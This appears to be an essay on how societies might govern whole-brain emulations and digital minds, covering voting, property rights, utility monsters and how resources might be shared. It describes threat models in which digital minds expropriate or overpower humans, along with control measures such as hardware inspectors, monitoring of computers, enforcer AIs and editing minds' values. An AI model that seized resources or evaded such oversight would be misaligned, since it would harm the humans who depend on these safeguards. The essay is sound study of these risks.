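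Emulations and humans would also want different things from the physical world. Digital minds need not suffer from pollution or bad weather, so they might reasonably vote to relax air-quality rules that raised the price of electricity, or to cover farmland with solar panels. Even if these votes were honest attempts to lower the cost of living for most of the population, they could leave humans with dirty air and expensive food.

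One possible safeguard is to give each group its own chamber of parliament and require both chambers to approve any law that affects both groups. Emulations would also have reason to want separate chambers because they could then vote more often than humans. At a hundred times human speed, a four-year parliamentary term would last 400 subjective years. Monthly elections would reduce the wait to about eight subjective years, but few humans would want to vote every month. In 1994 Hanson thought "one man, one vote" might need substantial changes, and noted that large families of copies would have obvious candidates to represent them in a legislature.

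Equal chambers would give each human nine times the influence of each emulation in this example, and a hundred times if there were 800 billion emulations. Separate chambers also have an ugly precedent in apartheid South Africa, which from 1984 had one for white voters, one for Indian voters, one for those it classified as Coloured, and none for the Black majority.

Belgium offers a better model, because certain constitutional laws there need a majority among both the French-speaking and the Dutch-speaking members of parliament, while ordinary laws don't. Humans could have a veto over a short list of matters, such as the seizure of their homes or the safety of the air. The list would need to be short because a veto over every law would let humans block a ban on torturing emulations.

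Reserved seats for humans would protect them only if they had enough to block changes they opposed. Twenty of 100 seats would be too few to stop an ordinary majority, but with 34 they could block any change that requires a two-thirds vote. Even then, the protection would last only as long as the majority respected it. At Zimbabwe's independence in 1980, white citizens made up about 3% of the population and had 20 of the 100 seats in the lower house. The constitution also set strict terms for taking land for ten years, including prompt compensation. Parliament abolished the reserved seats in 1987. From 2000, the government seized most white-owned farms, many on land that settlers had taken from Africans under colonial rule.

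South Africa's white minority, by contrast, gave up political control in 1994 without permanent reserved seats and has kept most of its property under a constitution that protects everyone's property rights. Two countries are not much evidence, but they suggest that a general right to property may last longer than a privilege for one group, and that old grievances matter. Emulations who had spent years working under conditions like Nadia's might feel that human owners had no right to the proceeds of that work.

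Residence rules would address a narrower problem. Emulations can move as quickly as files, so an employer could send 50,000 of them to a small county a week before its election. A religious commune in Oregon did something similar with humans in 1984, when it bused in thousands of homeless people before a county election. State officials responded by making new voters prove their eligibility at hearings. Requiring a year's residence would defeat most such schemes, but the US Supreme Court struck down a one-year requirement in Tennessee in 1972, partly because it kept genuine residents from voting. An emulation running at a hundred times human speed would also experience that year as a century. Nor can residence rules protect a human minority from being outvoted by emulations who really live in the county.

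Humans already tolerate some unequal votes. Wyoming's roughly 590,000 people elect as many US senators as California's 39 million. But a Californian can gain influence by moving to Wyoming, while an emulation cannot become a biological human. Separate chambers and fixed seats would permanently reduce the weight of an emulation's vote because she is an emulation. That is hard to justify for taxes and spending in general, but easier to justify for the few things that humans need to stay alive and that a majority of emulations might overlook.

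### Would emulations respect human property?

Hanson thinks emulations would probably leave human property alone even if they could take it. In 1994 he answered the fear of a violent takeover by asking what would happen if short people killed all the tall people one night. Short people might well win, but blond people could be the next victims, and some short people's best friends are tall. Because violence is more common between groups that live apart, Hanson advised letting emulations live and work with humans, and lend and sell through the same institutions. He warned that taxing emulations especially heavily or treating them as property might be unwise.

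In *The Age of Em*, Hanson compares humans to retirees. Workers don't kill retired people and take their savings, partly because that would threaten the legal and financial order everyone relies on, and partly because workers have personal ties to retirees. He admits that workers expect to retire one day, while emulations don't expect to become human. But he told MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy, that emulations would also have to retire, to a slower speed, after a useful career of perhaps a subjective century. A slow emulation living on her savings would be vulnerable in much the same way as a human, so fast emulations planning to retire would have a reason to defend the savings of people who no longer work.

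Guive makes a similar argument about AI in *The case for AI property rights*. Alaska's wealth, excluding federal property, is roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a civil war. Guive thinks they refrain mainly because nobody's property would seem safe afterwards, and people would stop working and investing. This reasoning applies even to owners who produce nothing. Salib and Goldstein (2026) base their case for AI rights on gains from trade, which Guive says assumes that AIs will want to buy human labour. That assumption would be false in Hanson's world, where humans live on what they own.

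Guive accepts that the argument fails if one agent dominates everyone else, if AIs coordinate far better than humans do, or if they can settle on a rule that protects only their own property. Shulman's groups of loyal copies might coordinate well enough to be a danger. A rule that protects only emulations is a more worrying possibility, because it is easy to tell who has a biological body. Emulations who confiscate only from biological humans might feel fairly safe from later confiscation themselves, whereas short people who rob tall people can't be sure where the robbery will end.

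Guive replies that most natural divisions between groups never lead to war, and that denying AIs rights would make the division between AIs and humans more prominent. In several slave revolts, rebels killed free people indiscriminately. Guive's argument seems right, and it gives humans who own property a selfish reason to oppose forced work. Nadia has almost nothing to lose from a war between AIs and humans, unlike an emulated banker with human clients and a human husband.

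Fear of economic damage doesn't always prevent expropriation. Zimbabwe's government continued its land seizures while the economy shrank by more than a third. Owners may also be wrong to assume that digital minds would have no use for physical property. In *3. Uploading*, Dearnaley rejects the idea that virtual palaces would satisfy ambitious emulations. He thinks they would still want power, security and admiration, as well as real houses for their biological relatives.

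*Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* suggests a deeper reason for doubt, which is that humans may cooperate with one another because their ancestors lived among people of roughly equal power, who could return a favour or an injury. Humans have not usually cooperated with animals when they wanted a forest or meat. If digital minds became far more powerful than humans, humans might be in the animals' position. The comparison is less worrying for emulations than for other AI, because emulations would start with human consciences and families. However, many conquerors had both and still robbed people who could not fight back.

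### Many revolutions in one lifetime

Human property might not be safe even if emulations respected it as well as humans do. Bostrom and Shulman point out that if wars, revolutions and confiscations kept happening at historically typical intervals, but measured in digital time, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them.

Suppose a major upheaval happens once every 100 subjective years, and each one has a 2% chance of wiping out human property. The table shows the resulting risk to a human owner over 50 calendar years.

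| Speed of society | Subjective years | Expected upheavals | Approximate chance of keeping the property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 50 | 0.5 | 99% |
| 100 times | 5,000 | 50 | 36% |
| 1,000 times | 50,000 | 500 | 0.004% |

If emulations ran at a hundred times human speed, the owner would have a 90% chance of keeping her property only if each upheaval had no more than about a 0.2% chance of wiping it out. Caplan likewise argues in Econlib (2016) that a small risk of conflict in each generation of emulations adds up to a very high risk over one human generation. He also expects the risk to rise, because after a few generations emulations would have their own identity and social networks, and humans would be a rich minority who contributed no work.

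The calculation probably exaggerates the danger. Thinking faster doesn't make ships sail or concrete set any faster, so revolutions that depend on armies and factories would not speed up a thousandfold. The upheavals might also end. Hanson told MIT IDE that emulations would typically run at 1,000 times human speed, but that their era might last only a year or two before something else replaced it. On the same assumptions, a human would then live through 10 to 20 upheavals and have a 67–82% chance of keeping her property. Those odds are much better than 0.004%, but few people would accept them for their retirement savings.

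Retired emulations would face the same danger. If one ran at human speed while other emulations ran a thousand times faster, they would go through about a thousand years of politics for each year she experienced. On Hanson's argument about retirees, some fast emulations would therefore have a reason to want unusually stable laws. However, those laws could protect retired emulations but not humans.

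Bostrom and Shulman conclude that human security would require "ultra-stable peace and socioeconomic protections". One method they discuss is to build minds that enforce a particular treaty or constitution, similar to Shulman's unchanging treaty inspectors. Two rival parties could build such an enforcer together, although the less technically skilled party might miss a weakness the other had hidden. Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge that the same technology could make a tyranny permanent. An honest mistake in the constitution would also be very hard to correct.

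Shulman and Bostrom also consider creating a large majority of digital minds who want to protect human rights and privileges. They compare this with societies that support the elderly, the disabled and the British royal family at some expense. With emulations, a government would have to scan people who already want to protect humans or edit the emulations of people who don't. Selecting people is more acceptable, but their emulations' views could change over a few subjective centuries. Editing emulations would be much worse than teaching children to respect the law, because children can question what they are taught.

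### Limits on enhanced emulations

Dearnaley proposes stopping emulations from becoming so powerful that human property depends on their goodwill. He points out in *3. Uploading* that even now the police fail to solve many crimes. A criminal who could think much faster than any detective, and have copies of himself work on the same plan, would be far harder to stop.

He might exempt one or two of the most harmless special abilities, such as backups, from his limits. To use the others, an emulation might have to accept supervision by a superintelligent AI or let someone modify her to care more about other people. He also wants a legal system run by a trustworthy AI at least twice as intelligent as the smartest emulation. Nobody knows how to build such an AI, and he accepts that making it trustworthy enough looks very hard. If someone built it badly or kept secret control of it, everyone would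 be at its mercy.

These rules could be oppressive. An emulation who must let the authorities rewrite her character before she may think faster is not choosing freely if every employer demands the faster speed. Strict supervision would also make some emulations very angry, which could provoke the sabotage that Dearnaley fears from an oppressed class. A commenter on Dearnaley's essay proposed going further in an emergency, by editing, monitoring and controlling an emulation in a laboratory to help humanity survive. He called enslaving and experimenting on such a mind "pretty dystopian", but would accept it if the danger were great enough.

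Limits are easier to defend when they apply to abilities rather than kinds of people. An emulation who runs at human speed, has no copies and has not enhanced herself is no more dangerous than her biological neighbour, so she should live under the same laws. If she wants to run a thousand times faster or direct 10,000 copies, the government could require a licence, as it does for people who fly aircraft or run banks. A human whose brain implant gave her similar powers should need one too. No licence should require changes to the holder's character.

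Enforcing all these rules depends on knowing what private computers are running. Without inspections, a company could evade its bonds and quotas by running a million unregistered workers in a warehouse. Bostrom and Shulman think society must be able to govern any hardware that could house digital minds, including by monitoring privately owned computers. They suggest that a digital inspector's source code might be public, so that everyone could check how it worked. But they expect cryptography to make some activities easier to hide, and Hanson predicted in 1994 that people might use it to conceal illegal copying.

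Inspectors could do much of the enforcement without searching an emulation's mind. A meter that recorded electricity and processor use would help show whether a machine licensed for one emulation at human speed was running fifty, without revealing what any of them thought. The meter could not show whether the licensed emulation was in pain, so an inspector could first ask her in private, and read her mental state only if she agreed or if there was good evidence that someone had altered her to keep her quiet.

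Inspectors who can read minds would be far more dangerous under a bad government. Bostrom and Shulman warn that new coordination technologies could make despots harder to overthrow, and a despot who could search stored minds might find dissidents before they spoke to anyone. Inspectors should therefore need a court's permission each time they search a mind, and some of the judges should be emulations.

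## How much of the world's resources should go to emulations?

Courts and inspectors can stop one group from robbing another, but they can't determine how much each group should have. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a creature that gets far more well-being from anything it consumes than other people lose by giving it up. If a sandwich is worth ten units of happiness to a hungry child and a thousand to the monster, a utilitarian has to give the monster that sandwich and each one after it, until the child starves. Nozick considered this an objection to utilitarianism, but no such creature was known to exist, so utilitarians didn't face the problem in practice.

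Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could make the problem of the "utility monster" real. They find the word "monster" insulting and use "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. A "super-patient" has higher moral status than a human, so its interests count for more than a human's equally strong interests. A faithful emulation would have the same moral status as the human she was copied from, so she would not be a super-patient. She could still be a super-beneficiary if giving her a good life took far fewer resources.

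### Could a faithful emulation be a super-beneficiary?

Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways digital minds might get more well-being from the world's resources than humans do. Only the first three in the table are fully available to an emulation that nobody has redesigned.

| Path | What it involves | Open to a faithful emulation? |
|---|---|---|
| Reproductive capacity | Copies quickly fill any available hardware | Yes |
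| Cost of living | Computing costs less than food, housing and transport | Yes, if hardware becomes efficient enough |
| Subjective speed | More experience in each calendar year | Yes |
| Hedonic skew | More time in pleasant states, with less boredom and pain | Only with editing |
| Hedonic range | Pleasures beyond anything a human brain can produce | No |
| Inexpensive preferences | Wants that are trivially easy to satisfy | No |
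| Preference strength | Wants stronger than any human's | No |
| Objective goods | More knowledge, achievement, friendship or virtue | Partly, given more time |
| Mind scale | Minds much larger or smaller than a human's | No |

The redesigned minds could have very strange desires and pleasures. One might want only that at least fourteen stars exist, and be satisfied as long as they do. Another might feel pleasures as intense as the worst human pains. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution gave humans stronger pains than pleasures because a few moments in a fire can deprive an animal of all its future offspring, while no single meal adds nearly as many. An engineer could design a mind without that imbalance.

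An emulation could get some of these advantages through editing, but Shulman and Bostrom warn that radical changes to a human mind could destroy personal identity. A violinist edited never to tire of any piece would probably be happier, but she might no longer be the woman who asked to be scanned. In *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* (2020), the philosopher David Mathers worries that boredom is useful and that a mind without it might repeat a single pleasure forever. Only someone who thinks pleasure is all that matters would consider that a good life.

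Mathers also doubts that one mind's greatest pleasure can be more intense than another's, because it is hard to say what such a comparison would mean. A commenter replied that someone could copy a human brain digitally and strengthen its experiences step by step, comparing each version with the one before. Emulation might therefore help test whether super-beneficiaries of this kind are possible, although the editing might make an emulation report that she felt better than ever even if she didn't.

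Caviola and Saad asked experts what share of digital minds' total welfare would, ten years after the first digital mind, belong to minds with over 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare. The median answer was 7.5%, and the most common was zero. Sceptics thought such minds would be hard to build and that few companies would have a reason to try. Others said the share would be close to either 0% or 100%, since even a few such minds could hold most of the welfare. The 7.5% median may therefore reflect a small chance that these minds will hold most of the welfare more than a forecast that they will hold a small share.

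### Copies, running costs and speed

Mathers points out that copying does not make anyone a super-beneficiary. Suppose 80 billion emulations and 8 billion humans are all equally happy and each need the same amount of resources. The emulations have ten times as much well-being in total, but they also use ten times as many resources. Mathers thinks Shulman and Bostrom confuse the claims of a large group with those of an individual who is unusually efficient at turning resources into well-being, though he allows that they may only have discussed copying in the wrong part of their paper.

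The distinction affects what would be fair. If the 88 billion people share resources equally, humans as a group get only an eleventh of the total, though no human gets less than any emulation. But someone who would benefit a hundred times as much as her neighbour from the same resources might claim more than an equal share. Copying still matters to Shulman and Bostrom's argument, because one very efficient mind might soon have all the resources it could use, and copying it would remove that limit.

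An ordinary emulation could be a super-beneficiary if it needed far fewer resources to live than a human does. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to sustain one human for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life for the same energy. Mathers objects that they offer little evidence that digital minds would take fewer resources to support, and their ratio is far from anything possible today. The average human accounts for roughly 2,400 watts of the world's energy use, so an emulation would have to run on 20 watts, about what a human brain uses, to reach that ratio.

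The Fudan team's human-sized network ran at 1/120th of real speed on about 14,000 processors. If each processor drew 300 watts, simulating one hour would have used about 500 megawatt-hours, some 200,000 times what the average human uses in an hour. Energy efficiency would have to improve about 25-million-fold to reach Shulman and Bostrom's ratio. If it doubled every two and a half years, that would take around 60 years. This is less than the century the median neuroscientist expected to wait for a human emulation, but nobody knows whether chips can keep improving for that long.

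Running an emulation faster need not reduce the cost of keeping her happy for each subjective year. Shulman and Bostrom cite Hanson's estimate that doubling an emulation's speed would about double the hardware cost, up to speeds far above a human's. The same amount of computing would then provide as much subjective time to one fast emulation as to ten slow ones combined. But speed would let one person benefit from much more money. A human with $10 million gains little from another $10 million, whereas an emulation could spend it on living twice as many subjective years before the end of the century.

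In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, Mogensen questions whether those extra subjective years would contain more well-being. He imagines that technicians record everything that happens in a woman's nervous system throughout her life, then run the recording on several computers. One computer finishes her life in less than an hour, while another takes decades. Many people think the two lives must contain equally valuable experiences, because they feel the same from the inside.

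Mogensen replies that this judgement assumes that subjective time is the right measure. He compares a mind that feels a constant pain for one second with a mind that feels the same pain for two seconds. Every moment of the shorter pain can be paired with a moment of the longer one that feels the same, but the longer pain is still worse. He also considers a theory on which time seems to slow down when someone's thoughts speed up relative to events around her. But a toothache does not seem any worse merely because the patient's thoughts were racing.

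If pleasure is measured by clock time, an emulation running at a hundred times human speed gets no more pleasure in a year than it would at human speed. But this would not necessarily favor humans. An emulation running at a hundredth of human speed would get a full year of pleasure from a hundredth of the computing, so the slowest emulations would become the super-beneficiaries. Halving an emulation's speed would also double the badness of its toothache, even though the emulation would notice no difference. That is hard to believe, so subjective time still seems the better measure, though Mogensen is right that its defenders need to explain why it matters.

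### One human or ten emulations

Suppose hardware has reached Shulman and Bostrom's ratio, and a remote settlement has enough spare fuel either to keep one human alive for a month or to run ten emulations for a year. The emulations run at human speed, and their lives are as good as the human's.

A total utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible, would give the fuel and every later delivery to the emulations. Shulman and Bostrom say that simple utilitarianism would have us transfer everything to super-beneficiaries and "let humanity perish if we are no longer instrumentally useful".

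A temporary shortage is an exception, because the human dies without fuel, while the emulations can be stored on a disk and restarted when the next ship arrives. If the ship is due in a month, even a total utilitarian should keep the human alive. The 120 months count fully against her only if the fuel can't be replaced.

Other theories that count only well-being offer humans little more protection. Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, imagines replacing a happy human with ten super-beneficiaries, each a hundred times as well off. This raises both total and average well-being, and prioritarians, who give extra weight to benefits for worse-off people, would also consider it an improvement. If each replacement makes the world better, the best world has no humans in it. Faithful emulations are a milder case, because ten emulations exactly as happy as the human they replace would leave the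 average unchanged, so someone who cared only about the average would have no reason to prefer them.

Some people think morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people", a slogan Shulman and Bostrom quote from the philosopher Jan Narveson. On a strict version of this view, the human should get the fuel if the ten emulations haven't been started yet, because nobody is worse off for never existing. But an emulation may continue the life of someone who already exists. A woman dying in the settlement's hospital could gain many years if she became one of the ten and survived the scan. The view gives a reason to make her first emulation but no reason to make copies. Once all ten emulations are running, they are existing people too, and the view no longer favours the human.

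Shulman and Bostrom object that a strict version of this view would give us no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. This is partly because climate policy changes who will be born, so people born into a ruined world can't complain that a different policy would have been better for them. Mathers replies that someone can reject that conclusion and still believe that adding happy people is neutral, because it can be wrong to leave a ruined planet to whoever comes next even if it isn't good to add more people. That seems right, so this defence of humans is stronger than Shulman and Bostrom suggest, although it protects humans only until the emulations exist.

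If the human owns the fuel, most rights-based theories let her keep it, however many emulations it could run. Taking it from her would be theft, though she could choose to give it away. Mathers warns that such theories may demand more than people assume. He mentions a paper arguing that contractualism, which bases morality on principles that nobody could reasonably reject, requires as much giving as utilitarianism does. Property rights also don't settle who should get resources that nobody owns yet. Bostrom and Shulman think most future resources, even within the Solar System, are in outer space. Letting whoever arrives first own them would favour whoever builds spacecraft fastest, which is unlikely to be biological humans.

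Mathers also challenges the idea that fairness requires equal payments. Many countries give disabled people benefits that others do not get, and few people consider this discrimination. A government could similarly pay humans more because they need more to survive. This is a good argument when a human costs two or three times as much as an emulation. If a human costs 120 times as much, the argument has to be weighed against how many more emulations the same money could support. Public health services refuse some very expensive treatments for a similar reason, because the money would save many more people elsewhere.

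### Is favouring humans like favouring a race?

An official in the settlement might admit that the emulations would benefit more from the fuel and still give it to the human because she is "one of us". Such partiality is not always wrong. Bostrom and Shulman note that parents can owe more to their own children while accepting that other children have the same moral status. But this partiality depends on relationships, which can exist between biological humans and emulations. If the official's sister is one of the ten emulations, loyalty to his family favours her over a human he has never met.

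Favouring unknown humans over unknown emulations is harder to justify. A white official would be wrong to favour white strangers when giving out scarce medicine, even if he too said he was looking after his own people, because skin colour doesn't affect who needs the medicine or what he owes them. Being biological is relevant because a human needs food and clean air, can't be paused during a shortage, and has no backup. An emulation who did not know whether she would be human or emulated could accept these as reasons to help humans first.

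If the official still favours biological humans after counting those reasons, his preference looks much more like racial preference. He could say that humanity is a community with a shared history, whose members may favour one another as citizens do. But an emulated schoolteacher who grew up among her neighbours shares that history. If surgeons had replaced her brain gradually, the official would have to say at which operation she stopped being a member. Loyalty to humanity would therefore be a poor reason to favour her neighbours over her, though it could justify favouring them over a mind that wants only fourteen stars.

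Acceptable partiality has limits. A father may buy his daughter a bicycle with money that could have vaccinated other people's children, but he may not take their vaccines. Even if the official may count a month of a fellow citizen's life as worth ten months of a stranger's, the emulations' 120 months still count for twelve times as much as the human's one month.

### The case for a tiny human share

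Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide the resources of a vastly richer future. Policy A gives everything to humans, and policy B gives everything to super-beneficiaries. Policy C gives 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. By total utilitarian standards, C is about 99.99% as good as B. They think C might also be more than 90% as good for humans as A, because 0.01% of so much wealth would still be a lot.

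Shulman and Bostrom prefer C partly because nobody can be sure which moral theory is right, and partly because both sides would gain by accepting it. If the supporters of A and B fought instead, with an even chance of winning, each side could expect about half of what it wanted. C would give humans over 90% of what they wanted and utilitarians nearly all. Shulman and Bostrom also want any compromise to guard against minds that produce suffering very efficiently, even at some cost to humans.

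Hong arrives at a similar division by giving priority to groups with less total well-being, rather than to worse-off individuals. In his simplest version, the value of a world is the square root of humans' total well-being plus the square root of super-beneficiaries' total well-being. If super-beneficiaries get *k* times as much well-being from each unit of resources, the best human share is:

1 / (1 + k)

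If emulations use resources 10,000 times as efficiently as humans, the square-root formula gives humans 0.01% of resources, the same share as policy C. Humans would get 0.1% if emulations were 1,000 times as efficient, and about 0.8% at the figure of 120 times from the energy example. Hong finds the match with policy C striking, but he was free to choose both the efficiency figure and the formula. Using a logarithm instead of a square root would give each group half.

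Hong would count humans as a separate group even among AIs with only human levels of well-being. He compares humans to Cantonese speakers in China, who might reasonably ask for schools and news channels in their own language. The comparison gives a good reason to preserve places where biological humans can live well, but a weaker reason to give them more of every resource.

Hong's theory also has a consequence that would be especially bad for poor emulations. He imagines a few very well-off people and an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. If the poor group is large enough, its total well-being is so high that, under the theory, adding one moderately happy person to the rich group can be better than doubling the well-being of everyone in the poor one. Copies living on subsistence wages beside rich humans could be in that position. Hong considers other ways to measure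 a group's welfare, but is also prepared to accept the result, because "sacrifices must be made for the sake of human survival". The sacrifice is too great when most of the people making it are poorer than those they protect.

### How rich would the world have to be?

Mathers complains that Shulman and Bostrom never explain why giving humans 0.01% of the world's resources would be 90% as good for them as giving them everything. He assumes they mean that extra wealth matters less to people who already have a great deal. That explanation is plausible only in a world far richer than ours. World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year, and 0.01% of it would give each of 8 billion humans $1.50 a year.

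For a 0.01% share to provide every human with $100,000 a year, the economy would have to produce $8 million trillion a year, about 67,000 times its present output. Reaching that would take about 30 years at the 45% annual growth in Hanson's 2001 model, or about 375 years at the present 3%. A government that adopted policy C too early would starve the people it was supposed to protect, so the human share would have to start much higher and fall only as the economy grew.

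Bostrom and Shulman later suggested several minimum shares for humans, which they consider increasingly hard to justify. The easiest to defend is a fantastically good life for everyone. Next is one quadrillionth of the accessible universe per person, or 0.0008% in total for 8 billion people. The most generous would leave humanity in control of perhaps 10% of natural resources and wealth, a thousand times its share under policy C. Guaranteeing a good life seems best, because it adjusts to how rich the world is.

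The claim that 0.01% is nearly as good as everything also depends on humans remaining biological. Mathers notes Bostrom's earlier suggestion that a very advanced society might invent new ways to make humans much happier that use a lot of resources. Uploading could be one. A biological human may have little use for a thousand times more computing, but if she becomes an emulation, it could give her nearly a thousand times more subjective life. Someone who plans to be emulated therefore gives up much more under policy C than someone who wants a house by the sea.

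Policy C also leaves it unclear how to classify a faithful emulation. She might be a super-beneficiary compared with a human but very inefficient at turning resources into well-being compared with a mind designed for happiness. If that mind got a thousand times as much well-being from the same computer, the total utilitarian who had given her the human's fuel would now take it from her. Emulations therefore have a selfish reason to support a guaranteed minimum for every person, regardless of how many resources it takes to run that person.

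### Would the bargain last?

Shulman and Bostrom think the harder problem is to stop humans or digital minds from violating the other's interests after the two have agreed on how to share resources. Humans have all the power before digital minds exist, so they can insist on a share. Once digital minds hold 99.99% of everything, humans could do very little to stop them from taking the rest.

If humans kept only a tiny share of the world's resources, others would at least have little to gain by taking it. A total utilitarian who confiscated the last 0.01% would increase the resources available to super-beneficiaries by only about 0.01%, which would hardly justify breaking a promise. If humans held 10%, taking it would increase those resources by about 11%. But a non-utilitarian, such as a developer who wanted a particular valley, might take it however small a share of the universe it was.

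Some emulations would also remember making the bargain. Someone who voted for it as a human and was scanned a year later could not fairly say that strangers had imposed it on her. This argument would weaken as her copies changed over subjective centuries, and it would not apply to minds that engineers designed from scratch.

Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it would be acceptable to design new minds that want to uphold human privileges. They recognise that many people would object to genetically engineering children to respect their elders, even if the children grew up happy and the method was safe. An engineer who sets a child's values before birth gives the child no chance to argue, as it could with parents who taught it those values.

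They give two reasons why digital minds might be different. First, there may be no natural default. A programmer has to give a new mind some preferences, so it may be reasonable to choose ones with good consequences. Second, an engineered child might have deeper desires that conflict with the ones her parents chose, whereas designers could perhaps build a digital mind without that conflict.

Neither reason applies to a faithful emulation. Suppose technicians scan Tomas, who spent his life campaigning to break up large estates, and edit the emulation so that he is glad to leave the land with its human owners. The obvious default was to leave his opinions alone. The new opinion also conflicts with his deeper commitments, since he remembers forty years of speeches and the families he made them for. The technicians could remove those memories too, but the result would be even less like Tomas.

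A mind's agreement is a better defence of an arrangement when the mind was built from scratch, but this defence still allows too much. A designer who has to choose some preferences could choose a love of unpaid work. Bostrom and Shulman's rule against creating miserable minds would not prevent this, because such a mind could be content. But people can treat a contented mind unfairly, so its agreement should not make an arrangement acceptable. A better test is whether the arrangement would be fair to someone whose preferences nobody had chosen for this purpose. A guaranteed good life for humans would probably pass this test in a very rich world, but permanent human ownership of all the land on Earth probably would not.

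If an arrangement is justified on other grounds, designing minds to support it makes it more secure. In Shulman and Bostrom's comparison with the royal family, British voters could abolish the monarchy if they changed their minds, which is partly why their support means something. Digital minds should likewise be able to find out who chose their preferences and why, and to reconsider them. That would make humans less secure, but a guarantee that depends on nobody questioning it would be very hard to defend to the minds that had to provide it.

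### Choosing not to create them

Humans could avoid much of this problem by not creating super-beneficiaries. Shulman and Bostrom cite the philosopher Nicholas Agar, who argued in 2010 that humans have a moral reason to oppose the creation of "posthumans" whose claims might override their own. Declining to create such beings does not wrong them, just as a couple who decide against a third child because they could not feed three do not wrong the child they never have.

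Shulman and Bostrom say that people who think adding good lives makes the world better would count a future without super-beneficiaries as an existential catastrophe, meaning something that drastically reduces the value of the future. Because it is uncertain whether adding good lives does make the world better, Shulman and Bostrom think it most plausible to set aside at least some resources for existing humans, even if super-beneficiaries would probably make better use of them.

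Hong goes further and suggests that worlds containing different groups can't be ranked against each other at all. Creating super-beneficiaries would then not improve the world, but once they existed, letting humanity die out would make it worse. A defender of humanity would want both conclusions. However, Hong admits that the same principle implies that creating a new group by oppressing people would not make the world worse, which is a strong reason to reject the principle.

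A better argument for waiting is that redesigned minds could suffer greatly. If engineers can build a mind that enjoys life a thousand times as much as a human, they might also build one that suffers a thousand times as much, by accident or out of cruelty. Nearly everyone agrees that we should avoid creating miserable minds, whatever they think about creating happy ones.

That argument does not support banning the first emulation of a dying person who wants to continue. About 60 million people die each year. If each became a single emulation, at Shulman and Bostrom's ratio they would use as much energy as 500,000 living humans. After a century there would be 6 billion emulations, using as much energy as 50 million living humans. A society could supply that much energy long before deciding whether to allow mass copying or build minds happier than any human.
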